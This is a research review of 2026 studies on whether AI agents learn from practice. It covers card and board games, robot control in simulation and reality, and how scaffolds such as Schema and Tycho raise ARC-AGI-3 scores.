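Epoch AI then gave agents a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest because the guide was close to an answer key. It later added a correction to the report, after a new guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions produced a larger improvement. The correction weakens what the original result had suggested, that agents couldn't play much better even when told how. At least part of the problem was finding a good strategy,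 which practice should help with.

### Newer models began to learn it

Epoch AI has since changed how it measures learning. It now compares an agent's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when given only two playthroughs, according to the benchmark's current page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Both scores are the better of two attempts, so the comparison doesn't reward an agent just for having more chances.

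At the end of July, these learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives (almost a quarter of the maximum score) from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but stopped because the extra practice had little effect.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports. The best human player had also used the card. Epoch AI now bans it because the benchmark should measure more than whether a model discovers one trick. A high score from using the card doesn't show that a player improved with practice, because a player could also notice the card's power on first reading it.

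The scores are sensitive to small changes in the scaffold, which summarises earlier material when an agent's context gets too long. Summarising sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points (nearly three objectives) and lowered Fable 5's by 11.9. These effects are as large as most of the reported learning scores, so an unlucky setting could hide real learning.

### Why the studies disagreed

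Singh and colleagues also tested the three models in Epoch AI's July report, and none made more than modest gains at chess. Opus 4.8 improved mainly against the easier set of opponents, from 0% to 19%. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from which models each group tested. Newer models have since gained two or three objectives from practice at Earthborne Rangers, which also supports this explanation.

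But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 learned Hex well and even GPT-5 Mini improved at the text games. Epoch AI does not name the models that had zero or negative learning scores in July, but it was running experiments on Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 August. If any of these three was among the unnamed models, it learned chess well and Earthborne Rangers badly.

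Feedback is a plausible explanation for the remaining difference. The chess agents received a grade for every training move, and the text games described the result of every action. In Earthborne Rangers, agents even had to work out which objectives counted towards their score. The effects of choosing a bad deck might not show until hours of play and hundreds of other decisions later. NetHack agents also had no expert grading their moves, and only one of six clearly improved.

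Game length probably matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of feedback because the longer games also gave less feedback. A scaffold may summarise the context several times during one playthrough of Earthborne Rangers, so a lesson that the agent doesn't write down can be lost before the game ends. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place. It concluded that the set-up did not bring out the agents' full ability to learn. Epoch AI broadly accepted this but declined to make agents reorganise their notes, because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every round included a separate stage for revising the files.

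Writing programs helped agents in chess, where software can search through moves quickly. A lack of coding tools is less likely to explain the poor results in Earthborne Rangers, because Epoch AI informally tried code execution, Claude Code and Codex and saw no significant improvement. Too little exploration may have contributed, but it partly results from the other problems, since an agent that can't tell why it lost has little reason to pick one new deck over another. The most useful next experiment would be to give agents expert comments on each decision in Earthborne Rangers and keep everything else the same.

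### Practice on working tasks

Games make practice easy to measure, but most agents do office or software work. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that agents must pass in order. Letting agents see what was wrong with a failed submission and revise it once raised the share of assignments they completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence about practice, because agents were retrying the assignment they had just failed, and passing it unlocked more assignments to attempt. The best system completed 47.7% of the assignments, which leaves plenty of room for practice to help.

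*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of practice and compares two places to store what an agent learns. The study used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of simulated apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model tried each new task 16 times in parallel, and only these first tries counted towards its score. It then received feedback and could learn from it before the next task. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped the agent with new ones.

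One version kept records of past attempts in the context window. Another updated its weights with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above their group's average.

| Where the agent stored what it learned | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.8% |
| Weights | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The context figures are for the best of four ways to choose which records to keep, but even the worst reached 43.5%, so keeping records helped this model more than changing its weights. The benefit varied a lot by setting. Success rose from 15.6% to 53.2% in the laboratory, but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on the database. Adding weight updates raised the average for all four methods, though the last increase in the table is small compared with the variation between runs.

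Keeping only successful attempts worked better on average than also keeping failures. This seems to contradict the results from the text games, where the memory system that ignored failures did poorly. But in the code repository, keeping failures worked better. Perhaps failures help when the agent can work out what went wrong and otherwise only take up space.

Experience also made the agent less careful. With records in its context, it looked up documentation less often and finished sooner, but it increasingly submitted database code without running a query first. Adding weight updates restored some checking. On one task that involved asking roommates for their share of a bill, the agent with records alone checked the requests before finishing in 1 of 16 attempts and succeeded in 10. With weight updates as well, it checked in 7 attempts and succeeded in all 16.

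### Losing what was learned

What an agent learns for a new task can damage its performance on an old one. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call this capability erosion and define it as

L_old(R(t)) > L_old(R(t−1)).

R(t) is whatever the agent changes as it learns, such as its workflow, skill library, memory or weights, and L_old is its average error on earlier kinds of task. For weights, the paper shows that a small update in the direction −g, which helps the new task, raises the old error by about (η²/2) gᵀHg, where η is the step size and H describes how sharply the old error rises in each direction. The old error rises most when the new task changes weights that the old tasks depend on. For memory and skills, the formula is only an analogy, because a folder of notes has no such gradients.

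In the main experiment, an agent started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and rewrote it while practising complex ones. With GPT-5.1 doing the rewriting, the agent then completed 41.8% of the simple tasks. A version designed to preserve what had already worked completed 52.8%. These figures compare two ways of adapting and don't measure how much either agent's performance on the simple tasks fell. The protected version also completed more of the complex tasks (33.4%, compared with 23.9%), so it may simply have produced better workflows. The unprotected agent added checks after each failure until its workflow began to reject valid actions.

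Evidence from the other forms of storage is weaker. When a skill library was full, the agent deleted the skills it used least, including ones it might need again. After moving on to geometry and number theory, an agent using GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% on algebra, compared with 84.4% for the protected version. Yu and colleagues used older and mostly small models, and the effect may differ in current ones.

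Agents can also get worse at a task as they practise it. At Go, Opus 4.8 began with a score of 40% and ended between 10% and 25%, even though it successfully used its saved files on more of its moves. Opus 5 improved greatly at Go until the final stage, when an error in one of its own tools caused a sharp drop. At chess, GPT-5.5 used its files on nearly every relevant move for seven stages and then on at most half of them, although the files had not changed.

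Losses of this kind need not be permanent if the agent's weights are frozen. An operator who keeps copies of the agent's files can restore the version that worked best. A test of the latest files could therefore underestimate what the operator can get from the agent, even after the agent has had plenty of practice.

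## Tests of language models controlling robot bodies

Giving a language model control of a robot is the closest AI counterpart to giving a person a new limb, because the model has to learn what its commands do to a body it has never moved. Since July 2026, several research groups have tested how well models do this, mostly in simulation. Models improved with practice in some of the tests, but they got very little of it, and a better interface or a newer model usually helped more.

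### The bodies and the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested twelve models on bodies ranging from toys to a humanoid. The toys were a pendulum to balance, a hopper to keep moving, and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game in which the player keeps a ball in the air with flippers. The researchers invented TwinFlipper so that no model could have read about it in training. The larger bodies were a simulated four-legged robot (the Unitree Go2, which can move in 12 independent ways), a simulated humanoid (the Unitree G1, with 29) and a simulated arm fixed to its base. The researchers also ran informal trials on a real Go2, the robot from Anthropic's Project Fetch.

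The models controlled these bodies through four kinds of interface, listed here from the lowest level to the highest:

- **Direct control:** the model chooses motor torques or forces at every step, or small movements of the hand in the case of the arm.
- **Programmatic control:** the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands.
- **Reinforcement-learning supervision:** the model designs the rewards and trains a separate small network to control the robot.
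- **Policy control:** the model steers a pretrained policy, a network that can already walk or grasp, with high-level commands such as a speed and a direction.

Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one. For the toys and legged robots, the researchers therefore stopped the simulated clock while a model chose its next action. They left it running for the arm, which doesn't fall over while it waits. The results with the clock stopped show what the models could do if they were much faster, not what they could do with a real robot today.

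Performance depended heavily on the interface. Several models wrote programs that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, but none got the humanoid up from the floor. When controlling the arm directly, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. All the models did far better when they could accept, edit or replace suggestions from MolmoAct, a pretrained policy for robot arms. They still did worse than MolmoAct alone on the standard tasks, partly because some overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, several models had some successes, and Mythos Preview had the most.

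### First tries and retries

The toy tasks let a model fail, see what happened and try again with its earlier attempts still in the context window. On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, the average first attempt was similar across most models, with the oldest two, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, very slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 pulled ahead on the retries. The exception was Claude Mythos Preview, which often did better than the others on its first attempt at the pendulum.

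A tester who allowed only one attempt would have seen almost no progress between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 on these tasks. The models do differ when they can retry, but it is less clear how much of that difference is due to learning. Berman and colleagues compare each model's average first attempt with its average best attempt, and the best of several attempts would score higher even without learning. If chance alone explained the gains, the old and new models should have gained about equally, unless the newer ones varied their attempts more. The researchers also saw newer models revise their strategy after a failure, which supports learning.

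### Practice runs down a hallway

A second experiment controlled the amount of practice. The model saw an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out all the Go2's movements in advance. It had no camera and could not correct the robot on the way. Models generally did badly without practice, but all of them improved after a few runs on the same course. Mythos Preview did well after a single run, the Opus models improved more gradually, and the smaller models also learned the course with enough practice.

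On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of movements, not how to plan a route. Perhaps the models also learn less from a failed run on a long course, because one early wrong turn ruins the rest of the run.

The easy course is a clear case of practice, because the model and the interface stayed the same while the number of runs increased. But the case is narrow, because the models were tested on the same course they practised on. Testing them in another hallway with different dimensions would show whether they had learned anything about how the robot responds to commands.

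### How far back the learning reaches

A single attempt with the arm can take hundreds of steps, so a model might gradually learn how the arm behaves. To check whether models did this, Berman and colleagues deleted most of the history during each attempt, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest twelve or six. They kept the early turns because models that lost the first turn forgot basic conventions and went round in loops.

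Deleting the middle of the record of each attempt made only Opus 4.6 significantly worse. In some cases performance improved, perhaps because weaker models get confused by old material. The researchers take this as evidence that learning is mostly short-range, with models adjusting to the last few steps but making little use of what happened long before. If the models had been building up a detailed understanding over the whole attempt, the deletion should have made them much worse.

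The test has two weaknesses. The ten opening turns may have contained the most useful lessons about the arm, and a modest drop would be hard to detect if successes were as rare as they were under direct control.

Later experiments with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released after the Anthropic study, give mixed evidence on whether older experience helps. In *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot using a limited memory of its own actions and their results. Its average progress score was 80.25 out of 100 when the memory held moments from throughout the attempt, and 73.50 when it held the first moment and the eleven most recent ones. This suggests older experience can help, but the comparison used only four tasks with five layouts each, and the researchers had already used the same tasks to choose their settings. In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao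 and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on other tasks with or without old images in its context.

All three experiments concern memory within one attempt, so they can't show how much an agent would gain by keeping notes from one attempt to the next.

### Aids that worked at once

Some changes to the interface raised scores immediately. The most effective one for the arm was a cursor, a small red X on the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X and query the identity and distance of the object under it. On a ten-task subset, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 successes in 50 trials). For navigation with the Go2, a compass reading helped every model tested.

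Other aids that seemed just as informative helped little or inconsistently. Maps that coloured the scene by distance and overlays that labelled each object made almost no difference to how well the models controlled the arm. A camera behind the Go2 raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. Berman and colleagues think the models mainly needed help with orientation, which a compass or a measured distance gives more directly than another picture.

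An aid can also mislead the model. In one trial with the real Go2, the researchers drew a mark at the centre of the camera image, and Opus 4.6 used it to walk straight down a hallway. In another trial, the model noted that a small bin was to the left of the mark and decided the way was clear. But the bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

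None of this involved practice, because an engineer supplied the aid and the model used it straight away. But it affects how to interpret a low score. Much of what Mythos Preview lacked was a way to measure distance, although its score of 6% suggested that it could hardly use a robot arm. Practice might have helped it judge distance from the images, but nobody tested that.

### Nine hours with the same task

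Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) test practice more directly in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*. They had AI coding agents build 25 simulations of physical work, including welding, pouring wine, folding laundry and driving a forklift. A model controlling a simulated robot receives camera images and readings from the robot, and has three hours to finish a task. Simulated time passes only while the robot carries out a command, so the scene does not change while the model thinks.

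Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra completed none of the 25 test tasks. With partial credit, scored from 0 to 1, the best model, Opus 5.5, averaged 0.06. On 25 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 32%, GPT-6 Astra on 24% and GPT-6.1 Terra on 12%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 29% of the easier tasks that used fixed arms and 20% of those that used a two-armed robot on a moving base. On the three easier tasks that used humanoids, Opus 5.5 completed one, a football task, and neither GPT model earned any credit. Aggarwal and Welleck call controlling robots with so many moving parts a major bottleneck.

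The researchers then gave Opus 5.5 three attempts of three hours each in 11 of the simulations. Every attempt started from the same scene. The model kept its conversation, code and notes between attempts, and its weights did not change. In one condition, it had only what a real robot would provide. In another, it could also read the task evaluation and the simulator's internal state, such as the exact position of every object. In a third, a model that had practised with the internal state then worked without it on new variations of the scene.

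| Opus 5.5's access | Average reward, first attempt | Average reward, third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and robot readings only | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Simulator's internal state as well | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Cameras and robot readings only, after practising with the internal state | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The first row shows a practice gain of 0.08 with the same model and scaffold throughout, which is more than half the starting score but small on a scale that runs to 1. Aggarwal and Welleck say that access to the internal state makes learning faster. The first attempt was much better with this access, and the model may have learned faster during those three hours. But the gain from the first attempt to the third was about the same with access (0.07) as without it.

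In the third row, practising with the internal state gave the model only a small advantage on its first attempt without it (0.17, compared with 0.14). The model then improved by 0.12, more than in either of the other conditions. Perhaps it had learned how to approach the tasks but still had to work out how to carry them out from images alone. However, the scores are averages over 11 simulations, and in this condition Opus 5.5 went from no credit to full credit in one of them, football. If each simulation counts equally, that change alone would account for 0.09 of the 0.12 gain.

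In the football task, Opus 5.5 had to make a humanoid robot kick a ball into a goal. It built a simulation of the robot, found that the robot could not stay standing, and designed a kick that struck the ball as the robot fell. It scored without ever seeing the goal. An agent that writes code can do part of its practice in a simulation it has built, while a person learning to use the Third Thumb has to practise with the device itself.

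Advice could replace some of the practice, just as good teaching shortened the process for people learning to use a vibrating chair or a picture-to-sound device. Aggarwal and Welleck let a new copy of Opus 5.5 ask for up to ten hints from a coach, another copy that had already attempted the task with access to the internal state. The coach could see the current state of the student's simulation but could not give positions or numbers. The student averaged 0.29 on its first attempt, better than the uncoached model did on its third. GPT-6 Astra tried for over four hours to hold a towel with two grippers at once and failed. Its coach suggested folding in stages with one gripper while the table supported the cloth, and the model succeeded about 40 minutes later.

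Researchers can also use a model's solutions to train a different system. For two tasks with a gift box, a model with access to the internal state wrote programs to control the robot. The researchers recorded 1,000 successful runs and used them to train π0.5, a smaller policy that takes only camera images and robot readings as input. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, matching that of Opus 5.5 controlling the robot step by step, and it worked about 14 times as fast. Although π0.5 learned from recordings rather than its own practice, a tester who examined only the language model would miss the skill and speed of the policy it helped create.

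### Choosing a place or choosing an angle

By autumn 2026, first-attempt scores on simpler tasks had risen considerably. Wu and colleagues improved GPT-6 Astra's success at handling objects with a simulated arm by changing one part of the set-up at a time and keeping whatever worked best. Each figure below comes from 60 episodes (20 tasks, each run three times).

| Set-up, with each change added to the last | Success rate |
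|---|---|
| Joint positions as commands, small images, medium reasoning effort | 43.3% |
| Target positions for the hand, in shorter movements | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort | 65.0% |
| Larger images | 83.3% |
| Several actions from one call to the model | 90.0% |
| A robot policy's suggestions, which the model refines | 96.7% |

The model had no more experience in the last row than in the first, so the whole rise comes from the interface and the amount of computation allowed. The 96.7% is probably somewhat high, because the researchers picked each winner using the same 60 episodes. On the full set of 120 tasks, the system succeeded 83.3% of the time. It also completed 15 of 20 trials with a real arm, while the original set-up completed 7 of 20.

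Choosing joint angles proved much harder than choosing a place for the hand to go. For a flat arm with two joints and segments of length L₁ and L₂, the hand's position is

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles. Software can solve these equations backwards to find the angles that put the hand at a chosen point, a calculation called inverse kinematics. Small errors in the angles matter a great deal. With the hand 80 centimetres from the shoulder, an error of 5 degrees at the shoulder moves it by about 7 centimetres.

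With joint positions as commands, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 43.3% of the time when it could use inverse kinematics software, which calculates the joint angles needed to reach a given position, and 20.0% of the time when it had to choose the angles itself. Similarly, in the experiments where monkeys moved a cursor with brain activity, learning depended on whether they could already produce the required commands. A model trained on many pictures and descriptions of scenes can say roughly where a cup is, but it has had little reason to learn which seven angles would move a gripper there. Practice might teach it some of this, but the software provides much of it immediately.

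Wu and colleagues also ran one small test of learning from experience. They drew 12 general reminders from failed attempts and added them to the model's instructions. Success fell from 65.0% to 60.0%, but that is a difference of only three episodes and could easily be chance. The reminders left out everything specific to a task, so the result doesn't rule out that detailed notes would help. Wu and colleagues also compare their system with SenseNova-RoboRSI, which uses the same model but learns from its own earlier runs. It succeeded on 57.1% of the 120 tasks, well below the 83.3% that Wu and colleagues reached with a better interface. The systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much SenseNova-RoboRSI gained from practice.

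Simpler commands can also help models control robots. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let models choose from a short list of actions, such as moving one step in a given direction or closing the gripper, and software turned each choice into a small movement. With this interface, general-purpose models could control several kinds of robot without being trained on them.

An interface helps only if the model can use it. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave models more video frames and corrected a misleading prompt in tasks where a planner carried out the movements. These changes raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 77.8% to 92.3%, but raised that of GPT-4o, a much older model, only from 30.8% to 31.9%.

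### Correcting a mistake

Models now often recover when a movement goes wrong. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's individual actions on 12 sets of robot tasks. Before each action, the model stated its goal, and a second copy of GPT-6 Astra later judged whether the action had achieved it. On a sample of 400 actions, these judgements matched people's initial labels 79% of the time.

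Almost half of the successful episodes (49.8%) included at least one failed action. The model later corrected 57.7% of its failed actions, for example by picking up an object it had dropped. It recovered from most failed grasps but from only about a third of alignment failures, such as a plug that reached the socket slightly off-centre. Allowing it more actions did not close that gap. Mistakes about what to do (choosing the wrong object or the wrong order) accounted for only 0.2% of failures.

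A model can correct a mistake without learning from it. If it sees a block lying beside the gripper, it can reach for the block again without remembering how it got there. To test for learning, researchers could stop an episode after a failure and give control of the robot to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the attempt. If the copy did as well as the original, the recovery would reflect the model's existing ability to respond to what it sees. If the original did better, it would have learned something from the failure. Du and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their recovery rates don't measure how much the model learns within an episode.

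### Examples from other people's attempts

GPT-6 Astra can also learn from demonstrations in its context window. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a real arm, its average progress score on three tasks was 14.45 without a demonstration, 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three. A person had recorded the demonstrations by guiding the arm through the tasks. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* that even a video of a person's hands could help. With such a video, GPT-6 Astra picked up a towel and a notebook in two of three trials each. Without one, it failed all six trials.

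These gains come from watching demonstrations, and they can carry over poorly to objects unlike those demonstrated. After seeing three demonstrations of folding a towel, the model scored 100 on the towel it had seen, 90 on a new one and 40 on a larger one. Liu and colleagues think it followed the demonstrated movement too closely. The demonstrations did not show what goes wrong with a larger towel.

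Demonstrations may also help stronger models less. In a pilot test for *VICTR* (2026), they helped GPT-6 Astra less than π0.5, which has extensive training on robot data. The researchers suggest that a model like GPT-6 Astra already knows roughly what a new task requires and might learn more from its own attempts, with feedback on which succeeded.

### A mistake repeated 23 times

Most tests of GPT-6 Astra on robots give it no chance to learn through practice. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested whether the model changed its actions after feedback within an episode, but erased its memory between episodes. Cheng and colleagues kept the model's own history within two tasks, and the model succeeded in all six trials, but they ran no trials without the history for comparison.

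Jedlicki and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 800 episodes that depend on memory, such as counting repeated actions or finding an object that has moved out of sight. The model had one try at each episode and carried nothing over to the next. It succeeded in 92.1% of them. People had scored 90.5% with an easier interface, in which they chose skills and a planner executed them.

In 23 of its 63 failures, the model was pushing a cube onto a target and declared the task finished when its last gripper command had been to close. These episodes counted as successes only if the gripper was open at the end. The model succeeded in 6 of the 29 pushing episodes, compared with all 21 episodes in which it could pick the cube up.

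An agent with a notes folder might have made this mistake once or twice and then stopped. If it had avoided all 23 failures, its overall score would have risen to 95.0%. Cheng and colleagues mention systems that could learn from such mistakes, including ASPIRE, which diagnoses failures in robot programs and saves successful repairs for later use. But an agent could learn this only if the feedback were informative enough. A message that the episode had failed would not identify the gripper as the problem, and an agent that had judged its push correct might still spend its next attempts changing how it pushed.

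## Gains from better scaffolding

An engineer could probably have prevented GPT-6 Astra's repeated gripper mistake by adding a sentence to its instructions. The score would then have risen on the first attempt, before the agent had practised. Other changes to the scaffold have much larger effects. On one set of puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol has scored from 13% to 100% depending on the software around it.

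An early example is SWE-agent, which John Yang and colleagues released in 2024. It gave language models commands designed to help them search and edit a code repository. Models solved more programming problems with these commands, without being retrained. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-agent among the work that showed that tool interfaces matter. Its own experiments use ARC-AGI-3, where researchers have since compared many scaffolds on the same games.

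### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do, what the shapes represent or how to win. In one game, LS20, the player has to change the symbol it carries to match a target before its energy runs out. The grid changes only when the player acts, so thinking takes no game time.

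Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules that the player has met before. The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with the sixth worth six times as much as the first. If an agent completed only the first three levels of a six-level game, at twice the baseline each time, it would score 25% × 6/21, or about 7%.

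Ten members of the public tried each game once. The foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished, and used the median number of actions among the people who completed each level as that level's baseline. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical person who solved the level, which is harder than matching a typical person who tried it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

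Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps another 55 semi-private, for testing companies' models, and 55 more fully private, for an annual competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so scores on public and hidden games are not comparable.

Because the levels build on one another, an agent can do well only by learning during the game. Its score reflects practice over a few hundred moves, but the agent retains nothing between games.

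### Remembering between moves

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no model it tested reached 1% on the semi-private games. The foundation had chosen a very simple scaffold, with no tools and a prompt of a few sentences. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the public ones.

OpenAI then examined its model's failures and blamed two features of the scaffold. After every move, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and in a long game it also lost its early observations. OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model produced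 about a sixth as much text as before.

Neither change gave the model information about the games, so much of the gain probably came from letting it use what it had learned. But some may have come from the model retaining its plan and carrying it out over several moves, which requires no new learning, or from avoiding an overfull context window, which OpenAI says slightly impairs performance. OpenAI gives no separate results for the two changes.

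According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, with no company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Its deeper objection was that scaffolds built for its games measure the intelligence of the people who build them. The foundation had hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested those scaffolds on the full public set. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

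### Writing the rules as a program

Schema goes much further than preserving the model's memory. It requires the agent to write down its understanding of a game as a program and gives it tools for testing and using that program. The agent works through four steps, in whatever order it chooses:

- **Write the rules.** The program takes the current grid, an action and anything it needs to remember, and predicts the next grid.
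- **Check them against history.** The scaffold replays every recorded move and lists the ones that the program gets wrong. A program passes only if it gets them all right.
- **Plan inside the program.** The agent names a goal, and a search method tries out sequences of moves in the program. None of these count as actions in the real game.
- **Act and verify.** The scaffold carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the surprise to the agent.

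On the third level of LS20, for example, the agent's program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. In the check, the program's predictions matched 138 of 139 recorded moves. After the agent revised the program, all 139 matched, and a search within the program found a 15-step route to the goal.

Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (at two levels of reasoning effort) on the 25 public games. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic scaffold, between 45.4% and 62.3% in their developers' coding scaffolds, and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema. Even the lowest Schema score, from Opus 4.8, was well above the highest score in a coding scaffold. Fable 5 finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline.

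An earlier version of Schema reached 98.98%, but partly by a method that inflates scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that when Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they reran it with Fable 5 and kept the better result. The later 99.2% came from Fable 5 alone.

Different groups have tested GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort in several scaffolds. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) built the last scaffold below and describe it in *Tycho*.

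| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games |
|---|---|
| Basic | 13.3% |
| Basic, with reasoning kept and old context summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, with files and code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Tycho | 100% |

Sol's weights were the same throughout, and it started each game with no experience of it. But each score includes what Sol learned during the game, so the table does not separate the scaffold's immediate help from any improvement in Sol's ability to learn.

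### Which parts of Schema help

To find out, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose | 58.8% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

Each part seems to help, but the order of the last four rows is less certain because a scaffold's score varies from run to run. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4 points across ten runs of another scaffold on the same twenty games.

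In one game, the agent had to arrange pieces so that their connectors met. When it worked from prose, it kept reconsidering which connections were allowed and took 1,219 actions to finish a level. With a program, it could list the possible arrangements and finished in 279. In another game, an agent without the check against history showed capability erosion within a single game. It changed its program to fit the current level, which improved its predictions for that level but lowered the program's accuracy on all recorded moves from 97.7% to 65.2%.

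In the version without a check during action, an agent assumed that it could use a refuelling station more than once. Its prediction failed, but it carried on for another 42 actions, went back to the empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. An agent can see evidence against its beliefs and still not use it, and here the scaffold helped mainly by making the agent stop and examine that evidence.

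PRO-LONG, a much simpler scaffold by Alexis Fox and colleagues, scores nearly as well as Schema. It saves every observation, action and result in one log, which the agent can search with code. According to Lehmann and colleagues, Fable 5 scored 94.6% with it in a single pass through the public games, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema. PRO-LONG does not require the agent to write the rules as a program, although agents sometimes did so anyway. Perhaps a capable model mainly needs a complete, searchable record of what happened, and can work out for itself how to learn from it.

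### Newer models need less help

Tycho's experiments directly test how much structure a model needs. In July the researchers compared four policies with Opus 4.8: reasoning without a program, having the model write one itself, letting it ask a second agent to build one, and having the scaffold trigger a repair whenever a prediction failed. Asking a second agent worked best, at 88.49%. Automatic repair produced much more accurate programs but scored only 83.07%. A program can predict every recorded move correctly without identifying the goal of the game, and time spent perfecting it doesn't always improve the next move.

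The researchers later repeated the comparison in a revised scaffold with four newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of GPT-6.2 (Sol and Astra). They ran each condition three times. Every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.68% on the public games, so the choice of policy could no longer make much difference to the score, but it still affected how many actions the agents needed. The GPT-6.2 models needed fewer actions when they had a program. The Claude models did not build one unless prompted, and they needed fewer actions with automatic repair.

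The cost had also fallen sharply. Opus 5 completed the public games in 6,641 actions for about $2,986. Less than four months later, GPT-6.2 Sol completed them in 6,626 actions for about $31.

This is good evidence that newer models depend less on instructions about how to investigate a game. However, all four policies ran inside Tycho, which keeps a structured record of the game, so the experiment didn't test the models without that help. Recent models could also have seen some of the games, or discussion of them, in training. The games had been public since March, and Zeng and colleagues list training cut-offs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and May 2026 for Opus 5.

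### Scores on the hidden games

Hidden games avoid most of the second problem, and the scaffold still matters a great deal on them. ARC Prize now defines two official scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own methods for managing context, such as keeping private reasoning between moves and summarising long conversations.

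ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

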